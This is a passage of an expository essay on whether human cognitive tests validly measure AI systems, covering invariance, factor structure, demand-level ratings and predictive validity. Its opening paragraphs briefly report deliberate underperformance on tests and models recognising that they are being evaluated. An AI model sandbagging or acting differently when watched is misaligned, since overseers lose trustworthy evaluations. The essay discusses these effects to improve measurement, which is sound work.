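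An item's content could affect a cognitive battery in the same way. Tests of social cognition often involve deception or hard bargaining. A model reluctant to engage with these topics might do worse on them than on equally difficult items about sharing a cake, and the profile would show that reluctance as a social weakness. Testers can check for this by writing matched items that differ only in topic. They can't rely on the developer to notice the problem, since, according to the publication Transformer, OpenAI wrote that it would probably fail to catch deliberate underperformance by GPT-6 Astra.

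A system may also behave differently because it recognises the test. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra had. Cognitive tasks are particularly easy to recognise, because almost nobody asks an assistant to repeat random digits or report the direction of the middle arrow. Recognition affects the score only if it changes how the system performs. To check, a tester can put the same demand in an ordinary request, such as a long email thread in which only one sender's instructions count. If the model does much worse there, the standard task overstates the model's attention in normal use, although the longer text may also have made the problem harder.

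Turn Bench suggests testing each system with many prompts and reporting the range of results, since no single prompt is sure to bring out the system's full ability. Reporting only the best result would be a mistake, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. To avoid this bias, testers can choose the prompt on one set of items and score the system on another.

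## Whether human faculties carry over to machines

A task can be free of shortcuts and awkward formats and still belong to a faculty that isn't coherent in machines. Psychologists usually count digit span as a test of working memory and the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as RED printed in blue, as a test of cognitive control. In one group of healthy adults, scores on the two tasks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .06, but among the 54 language models that Hou and colleagues tested, the correlation was .44.

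Psychologists group tasks under faculties such as "working memory" largely because people's scores on those tasks correlate. People's scores differ because of their genes, schooling, age and health. Language models differ in size, training data and later tuning, so their scores on the same tasks may not correlate.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a similar problem when they translate a test or give it to a new age group. They then check for measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both groups. In the simplest version, each item follows a straight line:

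score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the expected score at an ability of zero, and the loading is the number of points each unit of ability adds. Suppose ability is measured in standard deviations from the human average, and for people the intercept is 60 and the loading is 10. If the same equation applies to AI systems, a system one standard deviation above the average person should score 70. The table shows what happens if one part of the equation differs for AI systems.

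| Difference for AI systems | Possible cause | Expected score | How the system looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept of 50 | A strict answer format costs ten points | 60 | Exactly average |
| Loading of 2 | The task depends mostly on something else | 62 | Barely above average |
| Larger error | Answers change with the wording | 70, but widely scattered | Strong or weak, by luck |

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ). The distribution F of scores X among test-takers with the same ability ξ must not depend on their group g. Researchers usually check this by fitting the equation to both groups and testing whether the loadings and intercepts differ. Equal loadings are enough for some purposes, but a percentile that compares a system with people requires equal intercepts too. The check can miss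 a format penalty that affects every item in a faculty equally. If each item carries the same ten-point penalty, the scores look just like those of a group with less ability.

The check requires a sample of AI models, and nobody has settled what population it should represent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from a few originals. Invariance can also fail between AI models. For example, the MMLU exam has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a developer can raise a model's average by tuning it on law, though few people would say this makes the model more intelligent.

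### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare a human test given to an AI model with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their argument has four premises:

1. A psychological test is an instrument fitted to a particular population. Its designers choose the items and interpret the scores using a statistical model of how that population answers. This is why nobody gives a university entrance test to young children.
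2. AI models are outside that population, so the loadings that hold for, say, English-speaking adults may not hold for them.
3. The construct itself may not transfer. Psychologists formed their concepts by studying beings with bodies and social lives, and a model's behaviour may follow different regularities.
4. Human-like scores do not settle the matter, because they often have a simpler explanation. On a personality questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, a model that always gives the same answer can end up near the human average, since half of the items are scored in reverse.

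They conclude that a score on a human test does not measure the human trait in an AI model unless someone validates the test again for AI models. They would prefer researchers to develop new tests for traits on which AI models differ.

AI models clearly fall outside the population for which psychologists calibrated their tests, but the argument shows only that invariance is unproven. A researcher could check for invariance instead of giving up the test, and Sühr and colleagues would accept that. The argument also affects some claims more than others. If a system outperforms 80 percent of people at reporting the direction of the middle arrow, that result is true of the arrow task whether or not people and machines share any trait. The DeepMind protocol, which uses new tasks and a new human sample, can safely report such results. The objection matters when testers describe the result as attention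 and expect it to hold for other attention tasks.

Validating a construct can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in the 1970s that working memory is distinct from short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to show that the two are connected but separate. AI researchers have some advantages, such as being able to change a model's training data or internal activity and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts, as Gong did with the n-back task. They can also start every test afresh, because the model need not remember the last one.

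### Questionnaires are weaker evidence than ability tests

Much of the evidence that human tests fail in AI models comes from personality questionnaires. Sühr and colleagues examined the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was .60 in a sample of 470 people and .25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness accounted for 36 percent of the variation in people's answers and about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

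This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figure describes differences between people, while the GPT-4 figure describes random differences between runs of one model. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the questionnaire's 60 items. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable.

Comparing questionnaire scores with behaviour is a better test. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They also had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people, but not with the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism, the models with worse questionnaire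 scores sometimes behaved better.

One explanation is that human traits are the wrong ones to measure in AI models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 new items about things that AI models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five stable factors. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of .09 with the human ratings across the five factors, although the human raters and a panel of AI judges agreed fairly well (.51). Only wordiness showed much of a match. Because using traits designed for AI models did not fix the mismatch, the problem is probably self-report.

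These questionnaire studies are limited evidence about ability tests, because a model can describe itself as cautious and then act rashly, but it can't fake repeating nine digits. Poor questionnaire results are therefore little reason to distrust a digit-span score. They are a reason to distrust the confidence ratings used in many metacognition tests, since those are also self-reports. Contreras's work also shows that factors can be highly consistent and still have almost no connection with behaviour, which could happen with ability tests too.

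### The general factor and model size

Researchers have also looked for factors in the ability scores of AI models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models' results on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They had no prior theory of how models' abilities are organised, so they used exploratory factor analysis, which groups tests by the correlations between their scores. They found three factors and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

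Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies in advance which tests belong together and checks whether the scores fit that grouping. They took their groups from the CHC theory of human abilities. Of 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, they kept 591, dropping the rest mostly to avoid near-duplicates. The human groups did not fit the scores acceptably. A simpler structure fit better, with a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the variation and a narrower factor that combined reading and writing with subject knowledge. This is not strong evidence against the human groups, because most of the tests were MMLU subjects, which covered few of the abilities in the theory.

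Kearns compares the fit of the two analyses. One common index, CFI, is 1 for a perfect fit and should be at least .90. Another, RMSEA, is 0 for a perfect fit and should be at most .10. The 2023 analysis fit poorly, with a CFI of .70 and an RMSEA of .26, though Burnell, Hao and colleagues had expected this with so few models. Ilić and Gignac's analysis had a CFI of .98 and an RMSEA of .089.

Later studies also found a large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one dimension explained 90 percent, but with only 19 models and five benchmarks. A sixth benchmark added in that study, a hard test of general knowledge, had a correlation of just .04 with a programming test.

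A general factor can come from the choice of test-takers. If a school gave tests of reading, arithmetic and sprinting to all its pupils aged 5 to 16, the scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. Within a single year group, the correlation between sprinting and reading would probably almost vanish. Kearns argues that size has the same effect among language models as age has among the pupils. Samples often mix models whose parameter counts differ a hundredfold.

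To test this, Kearns took the scores of 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model adds a step to ordinary factor analysis, in which each ability depends partly on size:

ability = *w* × log(size) + remainder

Kearns also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, because a score cannot exceed 100 percent or stay far below the level of guessing. That gives four combinations, each with five factors.

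| Relation of score to ability | Size included | Two largest factors, share of common variation | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% and 16% | .088 |
| Straight line | Yes | Not reported | .089 |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41% and 37% | .062 |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41% and 36% | .068 |

The familiar dominant factor in the top row is related to size (R² = .47) and is gone in the bottom row. The third row undermines Kearns's conclusion that the general factor was a proxy for size and that including size reveals it as illusory. In that row, the dominant factor splits in almost the same way without any information about size, so the curve alone was enough to split it.

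Model size explains some of the correlation between tasks. Including size in the analysis improved the two indices that weigh fit against complexity, though the other indices became slightly worse. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48, so most of the correlation remained unexplained. Some of the rest may reflect the amount and quality of training data, which parameter counts don't measure.

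General ability could still be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Older children read better than younger ones, but their reading ability is real, and age is one of its causes. Size may likewise be a cause of general ability in models. However, the correlation does undermine the idea that a general factor in a mixed sample shows how abilities are organised within any one model.

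Kearns also checked whether the abilities predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components, and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant (p = .64).

The factors don't look much like human faculties. The first rises early as models get larger, and covers counting objects, reading tables and guessing which film someone would like. The second covers sarcasm, humorous names and logical deduction. The third, which appears mostly in the largest models, covers keeping track of shuffled objects. The three factors could reflect different kinds of thinking, or they could just separate easy, medium and hard tasks.

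### Human-like effects with different errors

General benchmarks are a poor test of human faculties, because their designers never meant to isolate them. *CogBattery*, by Hou and colleagues, uses laboratory tasks that psychologists did design for this purpose. Its 13 tasks fall into five groups:

- working memory: digit span, n-back, and operation span, in which the test-taker remembers letters while checking sums
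- cognitive control: Stroop, flanker and go/no-go
- episodic memory: two word-list tasks and one on who said what
- social reasoning: false-belief stories and nested beliefs
- metacognition: confidence ratings and bets

The 54 models come from 23 families, such as Llama and Gemma, and range from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues compared the models with people by condition and type of error, as well as on overall accuracy.

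| Task | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-back | "Match" responses to ordinary non-matching letters | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop | Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
| Flanker | Extra errors when the arrows conflict | 6 points | 13 points |
| Go/no-go | Responses that should have been withheld | 21% | 25% |
| False belief | Correct answers | 98% | 77% |
| Confidence | AUC for telling right answers from wrong | .71 | .57 |

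The flanker and go/no-go differences are within the margin of error, but the others are not. Nearly all the effects run in the same direction as in humans. For example, both people and models make more mistakes when a colour word conflicts with the colour it is shown in. A researcher who looked only for such effects could report that models have human-like cognitive control.

The errors suggest that models do not perform cognitive tests the way people do. On the n-back task, people and models both respond "match" more often to near-miss lures than to ordinary letters. But people respond "match" to true matches 37 percentage points more often than to lures, while for models the difference is 5 points. Many models respond "match" to almost anything. On conflicting Stroop trials, models gave the word instead of the colour 38 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people.

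Some of these gaps shrink in larger models. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess Stroop errors nearly disappeared, and none made a false response on the go/no-go task, whereas people did on a fifth of no-go trials. The excess false matches on the n-back task remained. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70 percent of the models scored over one human standard deviation from the human average, and larger models were not consistently closer to it.

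The metacognition results show how easily a human interpretation can mislead. In one task, the test-taker decides whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar and bets one or two sweets on each answer. In people, a high bet is a sign of confidence. Of the 54 models, 37 placed the same bet every time. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, was right 87 percent of the time but always bet low, which would look like extreme caution in a person. Hou and colleagues retested 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, then swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, so their bets mostly reflected a preference for a letter.

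The models had some information about which answers were right. Hou and colleagues reran the confidence task and measured the probability that each model assigned to its two possible answers. In the 41 models where they could do this reliably, these probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of .76, against .57 for the models' stated confidence on the same items. The weakness was therefore in how the models reported their confidence, which fits the evidence from questionnaires.

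### Faculty groups against random groups

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the five groups help explain how models' scores correlate. If digit span, n-back and operation span draw on a shared ability, a model's results on two of them should help predict its result on the third, even after accounting for its general level.

They left out one family of models at a time, so that scores from closely related models could not inform the predictions. They used the remaining families to build a baseline that predicts each task score from a model's general level on the other 12 tasks. Then they added the model's results on the other tasks in the same group as predictors. The average prediction error fell from 1.563 to 1.515, a 3 percent improvement, with a margin of error from 6 percent worse to 6 percent better.

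Hou and colleagues also compared the five groups from psychology with all 600,600 ways to divide the 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two. About 15 percent did at least as well as the psychological grouping. If the faculties organised the models' abilities, we would expect that grouping to beat nearly all the others.

A test like this could fail because it is too weak to detect anything, so Hou and colleagues simulated scores in which the groups held together about as well as they do in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, the correct grouping beat at least 95 percent of the random ones. The test's failure on the actual scores is therefore reasonable evidence that they lack groups as strong as those in people. The prediction gain is a weaker test, because it was clearly above zero in only 26 of the 100 simulations.

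It's less certain that people and models differ. In a sample of 345 people who took five of the tasks, tasks from the same group correlated .16 more strongly with each other than with tasks from other groups. For models the figure was −.02, but the margin of error for the difference between people and models includes zero. Tasks from the same group aren't very strongly linked in people either. Laboratory tasks often produce a dependable effect in nearly everyone, which makes them poor at ranking people.

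The models' scores share a general factor, which explains 39 percent of the variation and correlates .80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size lowers the factor's share to 27 percent. Both percentages are far below the 75 to 90 percent in the benchmark studies, probably because the tasks here are more varied. The strength of the general factor therefore depends on which tests and models a researcher chooses.

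Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results leave out the leading systems of late 2026. Only three of the models reasoned before answering, and only those three were better than people at separating true matches from lures on the n-back task. This suggests that reasoning systems could produce quite different results. The tasks were also text adaptations that no people took. Letters and word lists stayed visible, as the digits did, so several memory tasks required little memory. For that reason alone, scores on the "memory" tasks might well fail to group together. Hou and colleagues accept that their test cannot show that models lack the abilities.

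### Why a profile may not need separate factors

A defender of the ten faculties can answer that they were never meant to be statistical factors. A profile can list the abilities a system needs to do human work, however scores on those abilities correlate. A car inspection similarly has separate entries for brakes, lights and steering because each matters to the driver, whether or not worn brakes and weak lights tend to occur together.

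Measurement theory allows for this kind of list. Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective models, in which an unobserved ability produces the scores, from formative models, in which the construct is a weighted combination of the scores. A decathlon total is formative, and it would still be a sensible summary if results in the shot-put and the 1,500 metres were unrelated, as long as people agreed on the events and weights.

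Factor analysis can also miss serious weaknesses. It works on differences between models, so an ability that every model lacks produces no factor. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. In a sample of such models, memory storage would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis, even though it would be the most important line in the profile.

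This defence seems right, but it limits what can be concluded from a faculty score. If "attention" is just a name for the flanker task and a few others, a high score is evidence about those tasks and gives little reason to expect success on a different attention task. A low score no longer points to an underlying weakness that a developer could fix. The DeepMind protocol is meant to use tasks that expose specific weaknesses, so at least some of its faculties need to reflect abilities shared across tasks. Testers who claim only that their faculties are a useful list should report the task scores separately or explain their choice of tasks and weights.

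### A scale without a human sample

The alternative is a test whose difficulty does not depend on how people perform. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) presents one made of sequences, such as "H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N". The test-taker has to find the rule and give the next five terms. In this example, the terms are the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols, in order of atomic number.

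Software builds each item backwards from its rule:

1. A language model invents a rule on a given theme, with a set number of facts to look up and operations to perform on them.
2. A model follows the rule several times. The item survives only if the results agree.
3. The software decides how many terms to show. It adds terms until no rival rule of similar simplicity predicts a different continuation. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" is too short, because the next letter could be *c* (the *n*th letter appears *n* times) or *d* (one *a*, then every letter twice).
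4. A small model, called the reference machine, receives the visible terms together with a hint and has to produce the right continuation. The software looks for the least costly hint that works.

An item's difficulty is the cost of that hint plus the cost of using it:

difficulty = −log₂ P(hint | visible terms) + log₂(tokens used)

P is the probability that the reference machine assigns to the hint's wording, given the sequence. If P is 1 in 1,024, the hint contributes 10 bits. If the machine then needs 256 tokens to work out the answer, that adds 8 bits, for a total of 18. A systematic search through possible hints, starting with the most likely, would take at most about 2¹⁸ (262,000) steps, and each additional bit would double that limit.

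A weak examiner can use this method to set problems for a much stronger candidate, because the examiner starts with the rule and the candidate has to discover it. Of 151 items, 51 passed every check with a reference machine of 14 billion parameters. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve models, three times each. Success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −.79. The table gives the difficulties at which each model's fitted success rate drops to two-thirds and to one-third.

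| Model | Two-thirds correct | One-third correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 129 bits | 190 bits |
| Claude Opus 5* | 119 | 182 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 171 |
| Claude Fable 5.1* | 116 | 165 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 113 | 168 |
| Claude Sonnet 5* | 104 | 161 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88 | 131 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 123 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 105 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 11 |
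| OLMo-2-7B | 8 | 10 |

The models marked with an asterisk often refused to answer, so Hernández-Orallo used versions with a fallback. For the ten models that also appear in Epoch AI's index of general capability, the two rankings largely agree (correlation of .76). The hardest item is at 380 bits, so the exam, unlike a percentile scale, has room for much stronger systems. But the upper range contains few items, and with 51 items in total, small differences between the leading models mean little.

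GPT-5.6 Sol solves about two-thirds of items at 129 bits. No computer could carry out a search of 2¹²⁹ steps, so the model must be finding the rules in some other way. The bit figure is an upper limit on the search, and a better hint might lower it. The figure also depends on the reference machine. With a smaller one, the model's two-thirds point rises from 129 to 194 bits.

This test also depends on people. Its reference machine learned from human text, so a rule counts as simple if people often talk about the things it involves, and Hernández-Orallo acknowledges a bias towards English and Western culture. Each rule combines looking up facts and transforming them, which roughly correspond to Cattell's crystallised and fluid intelligence, respectively. Models tended to fail when a rule required many transformations and few facts. So far, the test covers only sequences and gives each model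 a single ability score. Hernández-Orallo suggests small interactive games as a next step.

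## What a profile predicts outside the test

A buyer reads a profile to find out how a system will do at work that isn't in the battery. Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores predict results outside the test. To measure it, testers could give a battery to a few dozen systems, have the same systems do real work, and see how closely the two sets of results agree.

A single overall score might predict the work as well as a profile does, so a profile is justified only if adding it to the overall score improves the predictions. The size of this improvement is called the profile's incremental validity.

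### A useful profile and a redundant one

Consider again Systems A and B, the invented pair that both average 65. System A scores 40 on learning and System B scores 90. Suppose testers measure how well many systems do office work with unfamiliar procedures, and fit this equation:

success = 5 + 0.7 × overall score + *w* × (learning score − overall score)

The weight *w* is the benefit of being better at learning than the overall score suggests. The table shows two possible results.

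| | Useful profile | Redundant profile |
|---|---|---|
| Weight *w* | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Predicted success of System A | 43% | 50% |
| Predicted success of System B | 58% | 51% |
| Differences between systems explained by the overall score | 50% | 50% |
| Differences explained with the learning score added | 63% | 50% |

In the first case, the profile shows a difference between two systems with the same overall score. In the second, the learning score may be accurate but hardly matters for this work.

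Testers must check the improvement on systems that they did not use to fit the equation, because extra weights can always fit some accidental pattern. With 30 systems and an overall score that explains half of the differences, adding nine scores of pure noise would typically raise the explained share from 50 to 66 percent, so a worthless profile would look slightly better than the useful one in the table.

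Earlier results on AI models are mixed. In *CogBattery*, the psychological grouping of tasks barely improved predictions. Kearns used a set of abilities to predict performance on held-out tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those of existing methods based on scaling laws, but the improvement over the best of these methods was not statistically significant.

### Rating the demands of each item

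In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict success on individual items. They gave each item a demand level and each system an ability level on each of the same scales. A system should usually succeed on an item if its abilities exceed the item's demands.

Of the 18 scales, eleven cover general capabilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and social cognition, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks or online) and volume (how long a competent person would need). A separate rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong. No scale covers working memory or processing speed. The 2025 preprint of the study describes both as not very informative about AI systems, although Hendrycks and colleagues include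 them in their AGI Score.

Levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each level should be ten times harder for people than the one below. About one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 item, and one in a thousand a level 4 item.

The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every item on every scale. It follows written instructions that include three example items for each level. Zhou and colleagues had it rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings.
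2. The system under test answers all the items. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek.
3. For each scale, the testers plot the system's success rate at each demand level and fit an S-shaped curve. The system's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities form the profile.

For level 3 of logical reasoning, for example, the third step uses only items rated 3 on logical reasoning and no higher than 3 on any other scale. Otherwise a system could get a low reasoning score from items that it failed for lack of knowledge.

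For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences, based on 3,785 items, of which it answered 62 percent correctly. If the testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest items, that percentage would fall below 40, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other systems took the test, unlike estimates from the item response models described earlier.

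### One item from rating to prediction

Zhou and colleagues give the full ratings for a medical question about a 58-year-old man.

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
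| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing what one knows |
| 0 | Abstraction, social cognition, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social sciences |

Applied sciences has the highest rating, so the question counts only towards level 5 of that curve. A wrong answer does not lower the system's ability score in natural sciences, because the system might have lacked only the medical knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues offer a simple formula to predict whether a system will answer an item correctly. For each scale, it uses an item response curve to calculate a probability, with the item's demand level as the difficulty and a discrimination of 1. It then combines the 18 probabilities with the chance of a correct guess. In the version that worked best, it takes the fourth root of each of the 19 numbers, averages the roots, and raises the result to the fourth power. This gives low values slightly more influence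 than a plain average would.

Suppose a system has an ability of 4 on every scale. For the medical question, P is 27 percent for applied sciences, 50 percent for natural sciences, and between 73 and 98 percent for everything else. If the answer can't be guessed, the formula predicts a 66 percent chance of success. That looks too high, because a system with an ability of 4 should get fewer than half of the level-5 items right.

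The shape of the profile also has surprisingly little effect on the overall prediction. If the system's ability in applied sciences were 6 instead of 4, P for that scale would rise from 27 to 73 percent, but the overall prediction would rise only from 66 to 69 percent, because the other 18 numbers would stay the same.

Across the whole battery, the formula's predictions separated the items a model got right from those it got wrong with an average AUC of .757.

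### How well the ratings predict new tasks

For their main results, Zhou and colleagues used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. They trained one forest for each model on the items' ratings and whether the model succeeded on each item. They compared the forests with two methods that predict success from the question's text. One summarises the words as a list of numbers, and the other is a small language model they trained for this purpose.

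On items from familiar tasks, the forest had an average AUC of .84, about the same as the trained language model. On tasks left out of the training data, it scored .81, against .79 for the language model and .74 for the word summary. On benchmarks left out entirely, the forest's AUC fell to .75, and the other two methods' scores fell much more. The forest's predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's average accuracy gives every item the same probability, so the AUC is .5.

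Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with fewer ratings to find out how much the separate scales contribute. They also asked GPT-4o to give each item a single rating for general difficulty, from 1 to 5.

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | .838 | .811 | .747 |
| 11 broader dimensions | .825 | .797 | .745 |
| The six most informative | .811 | .784 | .742 |
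| General difficulty only | .729 | .704 | .699 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | .742 | .701 | .644 |

The separate ratings predict success better than a single difficulty rating does. Their advantage is about .11 on familiar and new tasks but only .05 on new benchmarks, which most resemble the situation of a buyer with an unfamiliar job. On new benchmarks, six ratings do nearly as well as 19, although Zhou and colleagues used the whole battery to help choose the six, which makes them look better than they otherwise would. In the last row, an item's familiarity, length and answer format predict success fairly well without any rating of the abilities it requires, which is awkward for benchmark designers.

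How much a .05 advantage in AUC matters depends on how the predictions are used. Suppose a system fails at 20 percent of jobs, and a firm gives people the quarter of jobs with the lowest predicted chance of success. If the predictions follow normal curves, using all the ratings (AUC .75) would catch about 52 percent of the failures and leave a failure rate of about 13 percent among the remaining jobs. Using general difficulty alone (AUC .70) would catch about 46 percent and leave a failure rate of about 14.5 percent. Most of the reduction from 20 percent therefore comes from the general difficulty rating.

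The advantage also varies between models. In one variant, a single forest served all 15 models. Its AUC on new benchmarks was .80 for GPT-4o, compared with .73 for general difficulty. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, both AUCs were .67. A separate forest for o1 with only six ratings reached .74, so results for a single model on unfamiliar benchmarks are not very stable.

These comparisons provide more evidence about item ratings than about system profiles. Each single-model forest learns directly from that model's past answers, without using the model's 18 abilities, and the shared forest receives only an identifier for each model. The simple formula does use the profile, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how it performs when a model's 18 abilities are all replaced by their average, which would directly test incremental validity. An even better test would be to predict which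 of two systems with the same overall score does better on a new kind of task.

### Doubts about the ratings

The most obvious criticism is that a language model, GPT-4o, produced all the ratings. To check them, five of the researchers rated samples of 50 items per scale, with three people for each item, and discussed their larger disagreements. Zhou and colleagues found that agreement averaged .83 among the people and .86 between their consensus and GPT-4o, on an index where .7 counts as good. This suggests that the instructions are clear. But the raters helped write the study, and agreement doesn't show that the levels are right.

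GPT-4o, which rated the items, was also the most predictable of the 15 models. It was still the most predictable when Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the items instead, and the overall results hardly changed, so the explanation is probably not that GPT-4o rated items according to its own weaknesses. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave somewhat worse ratings and predictions.

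A level may not mean the same thing on every scale. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne story, a standard false-belief task, may be at level 4 for social cognition. By their rule of thumb, only about one person in a thousand would solve it. But in the human data that Hou and colleagues used, people got 98 percent of false-belief questions right. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the levels still need to be properly calibrated against people. Until that is done, a system with 4 in social cognition and 3 in logical reasoning isn't necessarily better at social cognition.

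The top of the scale is uncertain too. The battery has few good items at level 5 or above, and the best models still succeed on many of them, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation that partly assumes success falls to zero at level 20. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and the systems of late 2026 would presumably exceed the scale on more abilities.

### Comparison with tests of real work

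A more direct way to predict how a system will do at work is to test it on work tasks. For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent managed this on 2.5 percent of projects.

This figure could rise much more than the underlying abilities do. If a project has 20 independent steps and fails if any step fails, a success rate of 2.5 percent corresponds to 83 percent per step. An agent that succeeded at 96 percent of steps would complete about 44 percent of projects. Short cognitive tasks measure something closer to the success rate per step. To predict success on whole projects, a tester would also need to know how many steps each project has and how often the agent notices and fixes its mistakes.

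Success can also vary a lot between tasks within one job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim of safely building an automated AI researcher. Such a system could, for example, succeed at 80 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 30 percent of those that involve writing code for a large service.

A faculty score on its own only loosely constrains expectations about a job, because cognitive faculties can explain this gap or its opposite equally easily after the fact. One could explain the gap by saying that monitoring mostly requires attention, while writing code for a large service requires planning and problem solving. But GPT-5's profile from Hendrycks and colleagues combined strong mathematics with no long-term memory storage, so a reader might expect the opposite result, with a similar system writing code well but losing track of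 a training run that lasts for days.

In a real company, part of such a gap might come from the tasks rather than the system's abilities. Monitoring tasks may have a clearer definition of success, or staff may hand over easier monitoring tasks than coding tasks. To test whether a profile predicts such differences, researchers would have to publish the profile and its predictions before they see the work results. The method of Zhou and colleagues could in principle produce such predictions, since a model can rate any task described in text. However, they excluded items that require long answers or have several valid ones, so their new benchmarks consist of exam-like questions, which are very different from a freelance project or a week of research.

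Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how the ten faculties relate to performance on real tasks. They have theoretical reasons to expect a connection. For example, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding would probably do badly in complicated dealings with people.

They also say that a cognitive battery is no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do. In their view, tests of real work inform deployment decisions and help predict economic effects, while cognitive tests help explain failures and guide improvements. This division is sensible, but the role it gives cognitive tests depends on a connection between scores and performance at work that they say is still to be demonstrated. For example, a low planning score explains a failed project only if poor planning tends to cause such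 failures.

### The evidence that each use requires

A developer who wants to use the profile to diagnose failures needs evidence about their causes. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B got 61.8 percent on the easier half of OlymMATH, a mathematics test, and 59.1 percent on GPQA, a science test with lower reasoning demands. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower GPQA score to the scientific knowledge the test requires. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the scores, and the gap is small. To test it, a developer could add the relevant scientific facts to each GPQA question. If missing knowledge is the problem, these facts should raise the score a lot, while general facts of similar length should make little difference.

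The same approach works for a deployed system. If its profile shows weak memory, the developer can give it a summary of earlier work at each step and see whether it fails less often. The profile is a good diagnosis if this help reduces failures more than the same amount of help with one of the system's measured strengths.

Tracking change over time requires less. A company that wants to know whether its new model reasons better than the last one needs a constant scale and a measurement error small enough to detect the difference. It also needs fresh items of known difficulty and, with the demand-scale method, a check that any new rating model applies the levels as the old one did. The profile needs to predict success at work only if the company also wants to claim that the new model is more useful.

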